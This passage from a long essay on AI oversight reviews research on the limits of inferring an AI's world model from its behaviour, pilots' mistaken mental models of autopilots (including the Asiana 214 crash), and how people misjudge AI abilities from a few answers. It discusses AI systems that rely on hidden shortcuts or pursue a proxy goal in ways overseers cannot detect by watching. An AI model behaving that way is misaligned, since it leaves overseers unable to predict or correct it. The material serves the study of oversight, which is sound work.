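Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem of what behaviour alone can reveal in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They represent an AI's world model as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give the value of one variable from other variables and hidden factors. Such a model describes both what normally happens and what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside. The researchers claim only that an AI behaves as if it contained these equations, not that it does contain them.

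They are generous to the observer. The AI always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer can see what that utility is. The AI is also "grounded" in the setting where people have observed it:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their real probabilities when the AI takes decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the AI's model. The AI is right about what follows from each of its possible actions in that setting, so P̂_d equals P_d for every d. Training by trial and error might produce an AI like this. The observer also knows P_d.

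In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 (T0) and treatment 1 (T1). The outcome, Y, is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Blood pressure, Z, is also 0 or 1. A hidden factor, U, sums up everything else about the patient, such as fitness and attitudes to health, and takes five equally likely values. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at Z = 1. The table gives the outcomes of both treatments under two models the AI might have.

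| U | Z before the drug | T0, both models | T1, both models | T0 with Z = 1, model A | T1 with Z = 1, model A | T0 with Z = 1, model B | T1 with Z = 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

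Before the second drug, the models agree on every patient, and an AI with either one would choose treatment 1. Once the drug fixes Z at 1, model A predicts a success rate of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, while model B predicts 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients with U = 2, 3 or 5. The others already have Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Nobody has seen these three groups with Z = 1, so the observations don't limit what a model can predict for them under the drug.

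In the example, the real world works like model A, so an AI with model B will choose treatment 0 and expect it to work for 80% of patients, when it will work for only 20%. The AI's record doesn't reveal this error, because the AI was right about everything in the original setting. Like the soft toys at Ines's depot, the second drug separates two things that used to go together, in this case blood pressure and the hidden factors that normally determine it.

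### When an observer can rule something out

Observers can sometimes do better than this. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would be a bad choice under every model that fits the observations. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

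Their Theorem 1 covers changes that fix a variable Z at a known value z. Let c be what the AI knows about the case when it decides. The observer takes three numbers from the record for each decision d: s_d is the share of cases that have both c and z, m_d is the average outcome in those cases, and r_d is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Among all the models that fit, the lowest average outcome for decision d and the highest for a rival decision d′ are:

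- lowest(d) = m_d s_d / (s_d + r_d)
- highest(d′) = (m_d′ s_d′ + r_d′) / (s_d′ + r_d′)

The observer can rule out d′ if lowest(d) is greater than highest(d′) for some d. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, the AI is not even weakly predictable. In cases where Z had some other value, nobody knows what the AI's model predicts once Z is z. The first formula counts all these cases as failures, and the second counts them all as successes.

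If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, both denominators equal 1 and the condition simplifies to:

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d′(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1

To rule out treatment 0, the observer adds the share of patients with Z = 1 for whom treatment 1 works (0.4) to the share with Z = 1 for whom treatment 0 fails (0.2). The total is 0.6, which is too low. The total for ruling out treatment 1 is even lower, at 0.2. Subtracting 1 from each total gives the worst-case gap between the treatments, −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. Model B is the worst case for treatment 1, since 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

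Suppose instead, in an invented example, that 90% of patients had Z = 1 before the second drug. Of all patients, 80% have Z = 1 and would recover on treatment 1, and 70% have Z = 1 and would not recover on treatment 0. The total is 1.5, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Even if none of the remaining 10% recovered on treatment 1 and all of them recovered on treatment 0, the recovery rates would be 80% on treatment 1 and 30% on treatment 0.

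Neither of the two probabilities in the short condition can be larger than the share of cases with Z = z. So if the treatment doesn't affect Z, and Z had the new value in half of the observed cases or fewer, the observer can't rule anything out. This is a problem for overseers, who most need predictions about conditions that are rare or missing in the record.

No analysis can improve on Theorem 1 under the same assumptions. However, the theorem allows for every set of equations that fits, however odd, and an observer with good reasons to think some of them unlikely could still make a reasonable guess. In practice, the observer may also know less than the theorem assumes. Bellot and colleagues calculate how this affects the medical example. A positive number in the table would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the observer has learned nothing.

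| What the observer knows | Worst-case gap for treatment 1 | Worst-case gap for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and Z will be 1 for everyone | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which is present in at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
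| The AI is grounded, and 90% of the new patients have Z = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI is grounded, and something unknown has changed about Z | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any AI and any record of behaviour. If people know only that something about a variable has changed, they can't rule out any decision. The third row is closest to the worry about shortcuts, because the AI pursues something that merely accompanies what its overseers want.

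### The reply from competence

The observer in these results watches the AI in one setting. Competence in many settings is much stronger evidence, because a system that gets good results whatever people change must somehow carry information about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In the medical example, the overseer can distinguish the two models just by telling the AI that every patient now takes the second drug and seeing which treatment it picks. Richens and Everitt generalise this by asking for the AI's decisions under mixtures of changes. Suppose treatment 1 is better by an amount a after one change, and treatment 0 is better by b after another. The overseer tells the AI that each patient undergoes the first change with probability q and otherwise the second. A perfect AI switches treatments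 when qa = (1 − q)b. If it switches at q = 0.25, then a must be three times b.

With enough blends, the overseer can recover which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility. Richens and Everitt prove this for almost all environments that meet their assumptions. If the AI's results are slightly worse than the best possible, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

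A second theorem concerns competence at many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that follows instructions in a fully observable world with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Suppose the overseer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The overseer gives the agent a goal it can meet either by turning left first and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by turning right first and then having it open more than k times. The agent's first turn shows which result its policy treats as more likely. The overseer then raises k until the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at around 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

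Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by a limited amount:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in any goal the agent can handle, and δ is its highest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For the sticky door, with n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.092, so even a mediocre agent reveals a lot if it can handle goals with many sub-goals.

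The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the formula with n = 101 and a perfect agent allows an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without learning that the event ever happens.

### What the theorems require

Both theorems require much more access than watching the AI provides. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the overseer must know the AI's utility function, tell the AI exactly what has changed, and collect its decisions under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable. The AI's decisions must also not affect the surroundings that determine its utility. The 2025 theorem requires no access to the agent's internals, but the overseer must be able to set the agent's goals, and those goals must involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect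 agent with only immediate goals reveals nothing, because its choices are consistent with any set of probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that sometimes act at random and agents that can't see everything. Another of its theorems requires agents to be competent at far fewer goals. For agents that can't see everything, the goals have to refer to the real state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. For example, a sorting system whose goal is to pick out parcels that look fragile on camera doesn't need to know anything about glass.

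A system that relies on a shortcut has the competence these theorems require only in the range of cases where the shortcut works. The 2024 theorem requires good results under all the changes it covers, including putting brown tape on every parcel. Ines's system fails under that change, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to any other system that relies on a serious shortcut either, because any such shortcut fails under at least one of these changes.

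Another problem is that the theorems recover how the world works, while an overseer needs to know how the agent misunderstands it. The agent's model matches the world where the agent is competent, but there is no guarantee elsewhere. In a variant that Richens and colleagues suggest, the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes, and the overseer could compare it with reality. But this assumes that the agent has a single model and plans consistently with it, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't establish how an agent plans.

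The experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about them, yet the procedure still recovered the world's transition probabilities with a low average error. But the average is the wrong measure for finding shortcuts, because a dangerous shortcut may involve only a few transitions between states.

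In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine these transitions one at a time. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current state will exceed any fixed failure rate once its goals become long enough. They therefore certify individual transitions by testing the agent on goals that depend on only one transition. The recovered probability is close to the true value for certified transitions, but for the others, a false model of the world can make a failing agent look competent.

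In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. They make no claims about what the agent's model contains at uncertified transitions, because poor planning could cause the same failures as a wrong model. Certification requires a good estimate of the true probability, so an overseer can use the method to learn where to trust the agent, but only in parts of the world that the overseer already understands.

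### What narrows the possibilities

Interventions narrow the possibilities most. Asking the AI to choose for patients on the second drug immediately distinguishes model A from model B, and Bellot and colleagues prove that grounding in additional settings tightens the limits on what the AI will do in a new one. But it is hard to know what to change, because 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations to test. An overseer who doesn't already suspect blood pressure may never test it, even though the test would take only an afternoon.

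Prior assumptions also help narrow the possibilities. In the medical example, the limits become tighter if the observer knows that another measured variable accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery. But a false assumption can rule out the correct possibility. An observer who assumed that the AI's model was accurate would confidently predict treatment 1, and would be wrong if the AI had model B.

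A system's internal activity can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Richens and colleagues point out that reading an agent's activity may uncover knowledge that the agent fails to use because it plans badly, which their own procedure could miss. A model recovered from behaviour also doesn't show how the agent represents that model internally. The dispute over the orbit network suggests that a system can encode a quantity without using it on a new task.

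The second premise is therefore correct only with its qualification about assumptions. Anyone who can only watch, like the passenger in the car, relies mostly on those assumptions to draw conclusions. An overseer who can only watch an AI system needs assumptions that are true of that system.

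## What operators of automated machines understand about them

The argument's third premise is that the assumptions people make about each other also hold, or nearly hold, for AI systems. Airline pilots offer some evidence about a similar case, because they were supervising machines they only partly understood long before today's AI. Unlike most overseers of AI systems, they have manuals, simulator training and hundreds of hours of practice on one type of aircraft, and their autopilot follows rules that its designers wrote down. If pilots still mispredict the autopilot, overseers of AI systems have reason to worry about their own predictions.

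### Models that are good enough to use

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes a machine from three models people form. Designers and teachers have a conceptual model, which is meant to be accurate and complete. Users have a mental model, which they build up by using the machine. Researchers can form a picture of the user's mental model only by watching and questioning people, so claims about what a pilot believed are inferences.

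Norman studied people using calculators, computers, cameras and other devices, and concluded that most people understand them surprisingly poorly. Their mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, mix up similar devices, and have trouble using their models to predict what will happen next. They will also do extra physical work to avoid extra thinking.

Norman asked people to think aloud while solving arithmetic problems on different kinds of calculator. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, although only one kind of calculator needed clearing. Because this worked on every machine, they didn't have to remember which kind needed it. Norman considers this a sensible simplification, since an extra press takes almost no effort. But they didn't learn from the habit what the button erased. When one person needed to clear the display halfway through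 a problem, they hesitated in case the button also erased the stored numbers.

### Surprises in the cockpit

An autopilot has many modes, and each controls the aircraft by different rules. In one mode it may climb at a fixed rate, and in another it may hold an altitude. A mode error happens when a pilot acts as if the autopilot were in a different mode. An automation surprise happens whenever a machine behaves differently from what its operator expects.

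Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, which can fly a whole programmed route. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of these pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had flown another highly automated aircraft before were less likely to agree with either statement, but there were only 19 of them. The pilots' stories are more useful than these percentages, which are a poor guide to pilots in general because only 15% replied and those with a story to tell may have been keener to do so.

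In one report, the crew had programmed a descent, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the descent should have begun. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. While they were working this out, their speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots hadn't commanded, such as when the autopilot stopped holding a chosen rate of climb or descent because the speed had left its permitted range.

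Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the standard tasks, often by learning recipes, but even in the last sessions many did not fully understand how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during take-off and then struggle to say what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. The researchers then designed an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco to test 20 experienced pilots on these weak points. These pilots could also make the system work in standard situations but had problems in unusual ones.

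More experience doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in pilots' understanding. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots can work around the parts of the system they don't understand, usually by switching to a simpler mode. This is reasonable in a busy cockpit, but it means they seldom see the behaviour that would correct their mental model. The researchers blamed much of this on the displays, which scattered information about what the system was doing over several screens.

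### How a pilot's model shrinks

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, set out to explain and predict findings like these. In Javaux's account, training gives pilots a fairly detailed model of the autopilot, and experience then simplifies it. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, describes the two processes involved:

- **Frequential simplification:** pilots forget changes of mode that rarely happen, and conditions that rarely make a difference.
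- **Inferential simplification:** pilots merge rules that resemble each other into one typical rule, and lose the differences between them.

Both processes produce a mental model that is right most of the time. A pilot who has forgotten a condition that matters on one flight in 10,000 will correctly predict the automation's behavior on the other 9,999.

Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe a case on the Airbus A320. Suppose air traffic control has delayed a crew's descent, so they are too high on their final approach and have to come down steeply. They select a mode that holds a fixed rate of descent. They also set the target altitude to the height they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing, which is above their current altitude. If they then extend the flaps too early, the aircraft will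 be flying faster than the flaps allow. To protect the flaps, the autopilot switches to a mode that gives priority to airspeed and heads for the target altitude. This switch is harmless in most descents, because the target altitude is below the aircraft, but in this case it makes the aircraft start to climb.

This happened several times on real flights, and Airbus developed a version that keeps the original mode and reduces the rate of descent instead. Crow and colleagues suggest that the rule had dropped out of pilots' mental models because they rarely, if ever, see the speed protection activate during their careers. To foresee the climb, a pilot would have had to recall the rule and connect it with an unusual altitude setting during the routine task of extending the flaps.

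Pilots can't remember everything, so it would be useful to know what they can safely forget. In a study for Airbus, Javaux listed 268 possible mode changes on the A340 and asked seven instructors and test pilots to rate, from 1 to 4, how important it was to know each condition. Conditions rated above 2.5 would stay in a "minimal safe" model. The experts agreed about some mode changes and disagreed widely about others. They based their ratings on incidents they could remember, and Crow and colleagues report that this approach missed the A320 climb. Experts' own simplified models therefore limit their ability to list what an overseer needs to know about a machine.

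### Checking the pilot's model against the machine

A computer can look for such cases more thoroughly. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and gives the rules for how each event moves it from one to another. A program then tries the events in every possible order and stops if it reaches a state where the two descriptions disagree.

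Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew simulated missions. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should make the aircraft level off at the chosen height. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to the mode that levels the aircraft off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The altitude capture had armed, but the captain's adjustment had cancelled it.

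The autopilot's side of the example needs only two variables, the current mode and whether capture is armed. When the aircraft gets near the chosen altitude with capture armed, the mode changes to "levelling off" and capture disarms, because it has done its job. If the pilot then selects a rate of climb, the mode changes to "climb" and nothing remains to stop the aircraft. The pilot's model is simpler. Once armed, capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

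pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed) or (mode is "levelling off")

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Is capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | levelling off | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | climb | no | **no** | **yes** |

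The pilot's model leaves out the change of mode in the third row, which does no harm until the pilot adjusts the dial. Earlier in the climb, the same adjustment would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. A pilot who merges the two situations into one rule, as Javaux describes, will expect the same result in both.

The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer from the 1990s. Two other researchers had already found the problem by hand and proposed a change to the design. When Rushby checked the changed design, the program found a new disagreement, because pressing the altitude-hold button now cancelled the capture. Fixing that exposed another, in which pressing the capture button again didn't stop the levelling-off. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

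Rushby also modeled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. The program found many errors, but they disappeared when the design included a light showing whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before each action. A display can therefore make up for faulty memory if the designers know which fact to show.

Rushby doesn't know how closely the example matches the real autopilot, and the pilot in it is invented, though plausible, and never distracted. However, Rushby argues that designers seldom need to know what a particular pilot believes. In most reported surprises, the cause is a design so poor that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately, often because the next change of mode depends on something the cockpit doesn't show. Rushby therefore proposes that designers apply Javaux's two simplifications to the model in the manual, check the result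 against the machine, and keep changing the machine until the simplified model predicts what it does.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

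The aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that this altitude was 3,000 feet, so the autopilot received a command to climb. The pilot responded by bringing the engines back to idle. The 777's autothrottle normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, but in these circumstances it goes into a mode called hold, in which it does not move the throttles.

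The crew could still have restored automatic speed control, although they don't seem to have known this. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that gives steering guidance. According to NTSB slides on the accident, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time, but they never were. The engines stayed at idle, and at about 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute. The other pilot called out the speed and added thrust at 90 feet, which was too late.

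FlightGlobal reported from the public hearing that the pilot flying had told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed. Other 777 and 787 pilots had shown a similar lack of understanding. Asiana considered the pilots' belief reasonable and the design at fault. The broadcaster KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident.

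The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored airspeed inadequately and were late in deciding to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and the inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training among the contributing factors.

The pilot's expectation looks like a product of Javaux's two processes, although nobody can confirm this from the outside. "The autothrottle looks after the speed" is a good summary that omits a rare exception. The flight also resembles the A320 case, since in both a pilot who wanted to descend had set an altitude above the aircraft and then triggered a mode that headed for it. But a false mental model wasn't enough to cause the crash. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and a crew who watched it could have saved the aircraft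 without understanding hold mode.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of this should apply to overseers of AI systems too. People will forget rare exceptions and merge similar rules whatever machine they use, because human memory works that way. Routine work will also seem to confirm a false mental model, as it did for Ines, who believed her system recognised glassware.

Updates are another problem that automated machines and AI systems share. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of trouble with entering data, many of them because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. AI systems change faster and less predictably. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, point out that this makes it hard even to define a correct mental model of an AI writing assistant.

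Trained AI systems differ from machines like autopilots in how people can find out that a mental model is wrong. Rushby could check the pilot's mental model against the autopilot's rules, and investigators in the Asiana case could look up what hold mode does. A trained system has no such list of modes and conditions. Its developers have every number in the network, but the numbers are not a list of rules, and nobody chose the rule that the system ended up with. The developers can specify what the system should do, such as sending fragile parcels down the right chute, but a shortcut meets that specification in familiar cases, so checking those cases against it doesn't reveal the shortcut. Overseers have to infer the rule from the system's behaviour, as participants do in experiments on learning an algorithm's hidden rule, but outside the laboratory nobody has the correct rule to check their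 answers against.

An exhaustive search is also much harder for a language model, which accepts any text, than for an autopilot, which Rushby could reduce to a handful of states because its designers had built it out of modes. Rushby suggests judging whether a machine is too complex for people by how many states the simplest adequate mental model of it needs. For a trained model, nobody knows in advance whether any adequate mental model is small enough for a person to use. The formula search on the orbit network is a discouraging example, because it returned a different law for every sample.

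People who oversee AI may also lack an independent way to check it. A pilot who poorly understands the autothrottle can still see from the airspeed indicator that the aircraft is too slow. Someone who relies on an AI system to judge what they can't easily judge themselves has no such instrument, so they depend more on knowing when the system is likely to fail.

### Does understanding an AI writing assistant improve oversight?

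Safety engineers generally assume that people who understand a machine better will supervise it better. Rismani and colleagues cite some evidence for this from driving, where people who understand how adaptive cruise control works are better at overriding it than people who only know which buttons to press. They tested whether the same is true of an AI writing assistant.

Researchers recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Participants could press a key to see up to five suggestions for how to continue, generated by an older language model, GPT-3.5. The researchers had the system put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked,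 including how the text already on the page affects the suggestions and how the system filters them. A quiz showed that the second group had learned more about how the assistant worked.

This group's letters needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly, although the researchers had expected the group to catch more of the mistakes. The difference was moderately large (0.67 standard deviations). These participants had also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. They rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or the relevance, flow and tone of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the explanation made participants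 trust the system too much.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. In a pilot study with eight people, the difference went the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who had seen the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, two-thirds of the group with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the group with the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but they don't report checking whether it affected the grammar scores, which it could easily do. The study is better evidence that an explanation doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

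The content of the explanation matters too. The system chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so the longer video could not have helped anyone predict where the mistakes would be. Participants had to read each suggestion carefully, which they could do equally well without knowing how the assistant worked. In the combat-game study, by contrast, participants who understood the planted fault knew exactly when the AI would fail.

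## How people generalise from an AI system's successes and failures

Most people who use an AI system know little about how it works. They see it do some things well and others badly, and use that to judge what else they can trust it with. Generalising from a few answers requires assumptions about which abilities go together, and people have learned those assumptions from their experience of other people. For example, they might assume that a colleague who can't split a restaurant bill probably can't be trusted with the company's accounts.

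Applying such assumptions to a machine is a form of projection, which means predicting an AI system's behaviour by assuming that what is hard, natural or preferable for people is also hard, natural or preferable for the system. People have a similar habit of assuming that others know what they know. The argument's third premise is in effect that projection works well enough on AI systems for overseers to rely on it.

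### One ladder of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the projection of difficulty with a simple model. The observer believes that every agent has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Exam boards use models like this for pupils. Projection enters when the observer judges how hard a task is for an AI:

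perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, where the observer knows what is hard for the AI, to 1, where the observer assumes that all tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for the AI as for people.

In an invented example, an observer with λ = 1 thinks a new AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would get 95% of easy questions right, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones. A weak one would get 75%, 40% and 10%. In fact, this AI is right 70% of the time at every level of difficulty. The table shows what the observer expects after seeing one answer.

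| What the observer has seen | Expected success on easy questions | On medium questions | On hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| A wrong answer to an easy question | 78% | 47% | 18% |
| A wrong answer to a hard question | 81% | 52% | 25% |
| A right answer to a hard question | 92% | 74% | 53% |
| *The AI's true success rate* | *70%* | *70%* | *70%* |

After seeing the AI get one easy question wrong, the observer expects it to fail more often than not on all harder questions, but still overestimates how well it will do on easy ones.

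More evidence won't necessarily help. An observer who sees only easy questions will think an AI with a 70% success rate is much more likely to be weak than strong, and will expect it to get 10% of hard questions right. An observer who sees only hard questions will think the same AI is strong and expect it to get 95% of easy ones right. Someone who sees plenty of both will settle on "strong", because it fits the results less badly than "weak", and will keep trusting the AI too much with easy questions.

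### Maths questions and a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of human difficulty.

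That December, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned more for accurate estimates. From the easiest questions to the hardest, the estimates fell from around 90% to 65% for ChatGPT and from 85% to 30% for the random person. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, as the ladder predicts.

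The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully and think machines are better at maths. The second reading has some support, because the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people gave estimates with almost the same slope as those for ChatGPT.

Participants then saw one of the agent's answers and revised their estimate for a different question. For every 10 percentage points of human difficulty, a right answer from ChatGPT raised their estimates by 1.6 points more, and a wrong answer lowered them by 0.8 points less. Both effects fit the ladder, but the one for wrong answers is small.

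In August 2024, the researchers tested whether practice would correct the mistake. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, either to an AI or to a random person, and saw each result. Coloured borders marked each problem as easy or hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones.

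Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to another 58 as a black box. In the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group was also more likely to choose the best policy (73% versus 55%). In an earlier and larger sample, describing the AI as a black box also made people less likely to choose it for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. The researchers think many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

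They also studied projection with a real chatbot, Dewey, which the website ParentData.org uses to match each question to a library of answers that its staff have checked. The answers are sound, but Dewey sometimes picks one that answers a different question. In July and August 2024, the researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless, and only the type of useless answer varied between participants. When a parent had asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, some participants saw advice about where to install a car seat and others saw an answer about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way.

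Participants' estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the stranger mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used it, compared with 3.3% of the second, a difference of only about nine people.

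Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey's stranger mistakes are hardly better evidence against it than its other mistakes, because it matches texts by its own measure of similarity and most of its answers are very useful. This is plausible, but the experiment only measured how parents reacted to strange mistakes. It didn't test whether a system that makes them is also wrong more often.

### When a right answer inspires too much confidence

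People also have to judge whether an AI system that succeeds in one subject will also succeed in another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the human generalisation function to describe this judgement. The function gives how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another.

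The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change them.

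BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict whether seeing an AI system's answer to one question would change a person's belief about how it would do on another, based on the text of both questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81, while GPT-4 scored 0.64 after seeing ten examples. According to BERT's predictions, wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones. For example, it predicts that a right answer to a basic question about colour makes little difference to what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer makes a change more likely. Someone who ranks questions by difficulty would respond in this way.

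Vafa and colleagues then asked which models suit the way people generalise. A more capable model can be less accurate in use, as an example based on theirs shows. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both models will probably give Model 1 only arithmetic and Model 2 all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, Model 1 gets all 100 right and Model 2 gets 200 out of 300.

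To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability the person assigns to a correct answer. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. A person should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled them so that the maximum is 1.

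| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
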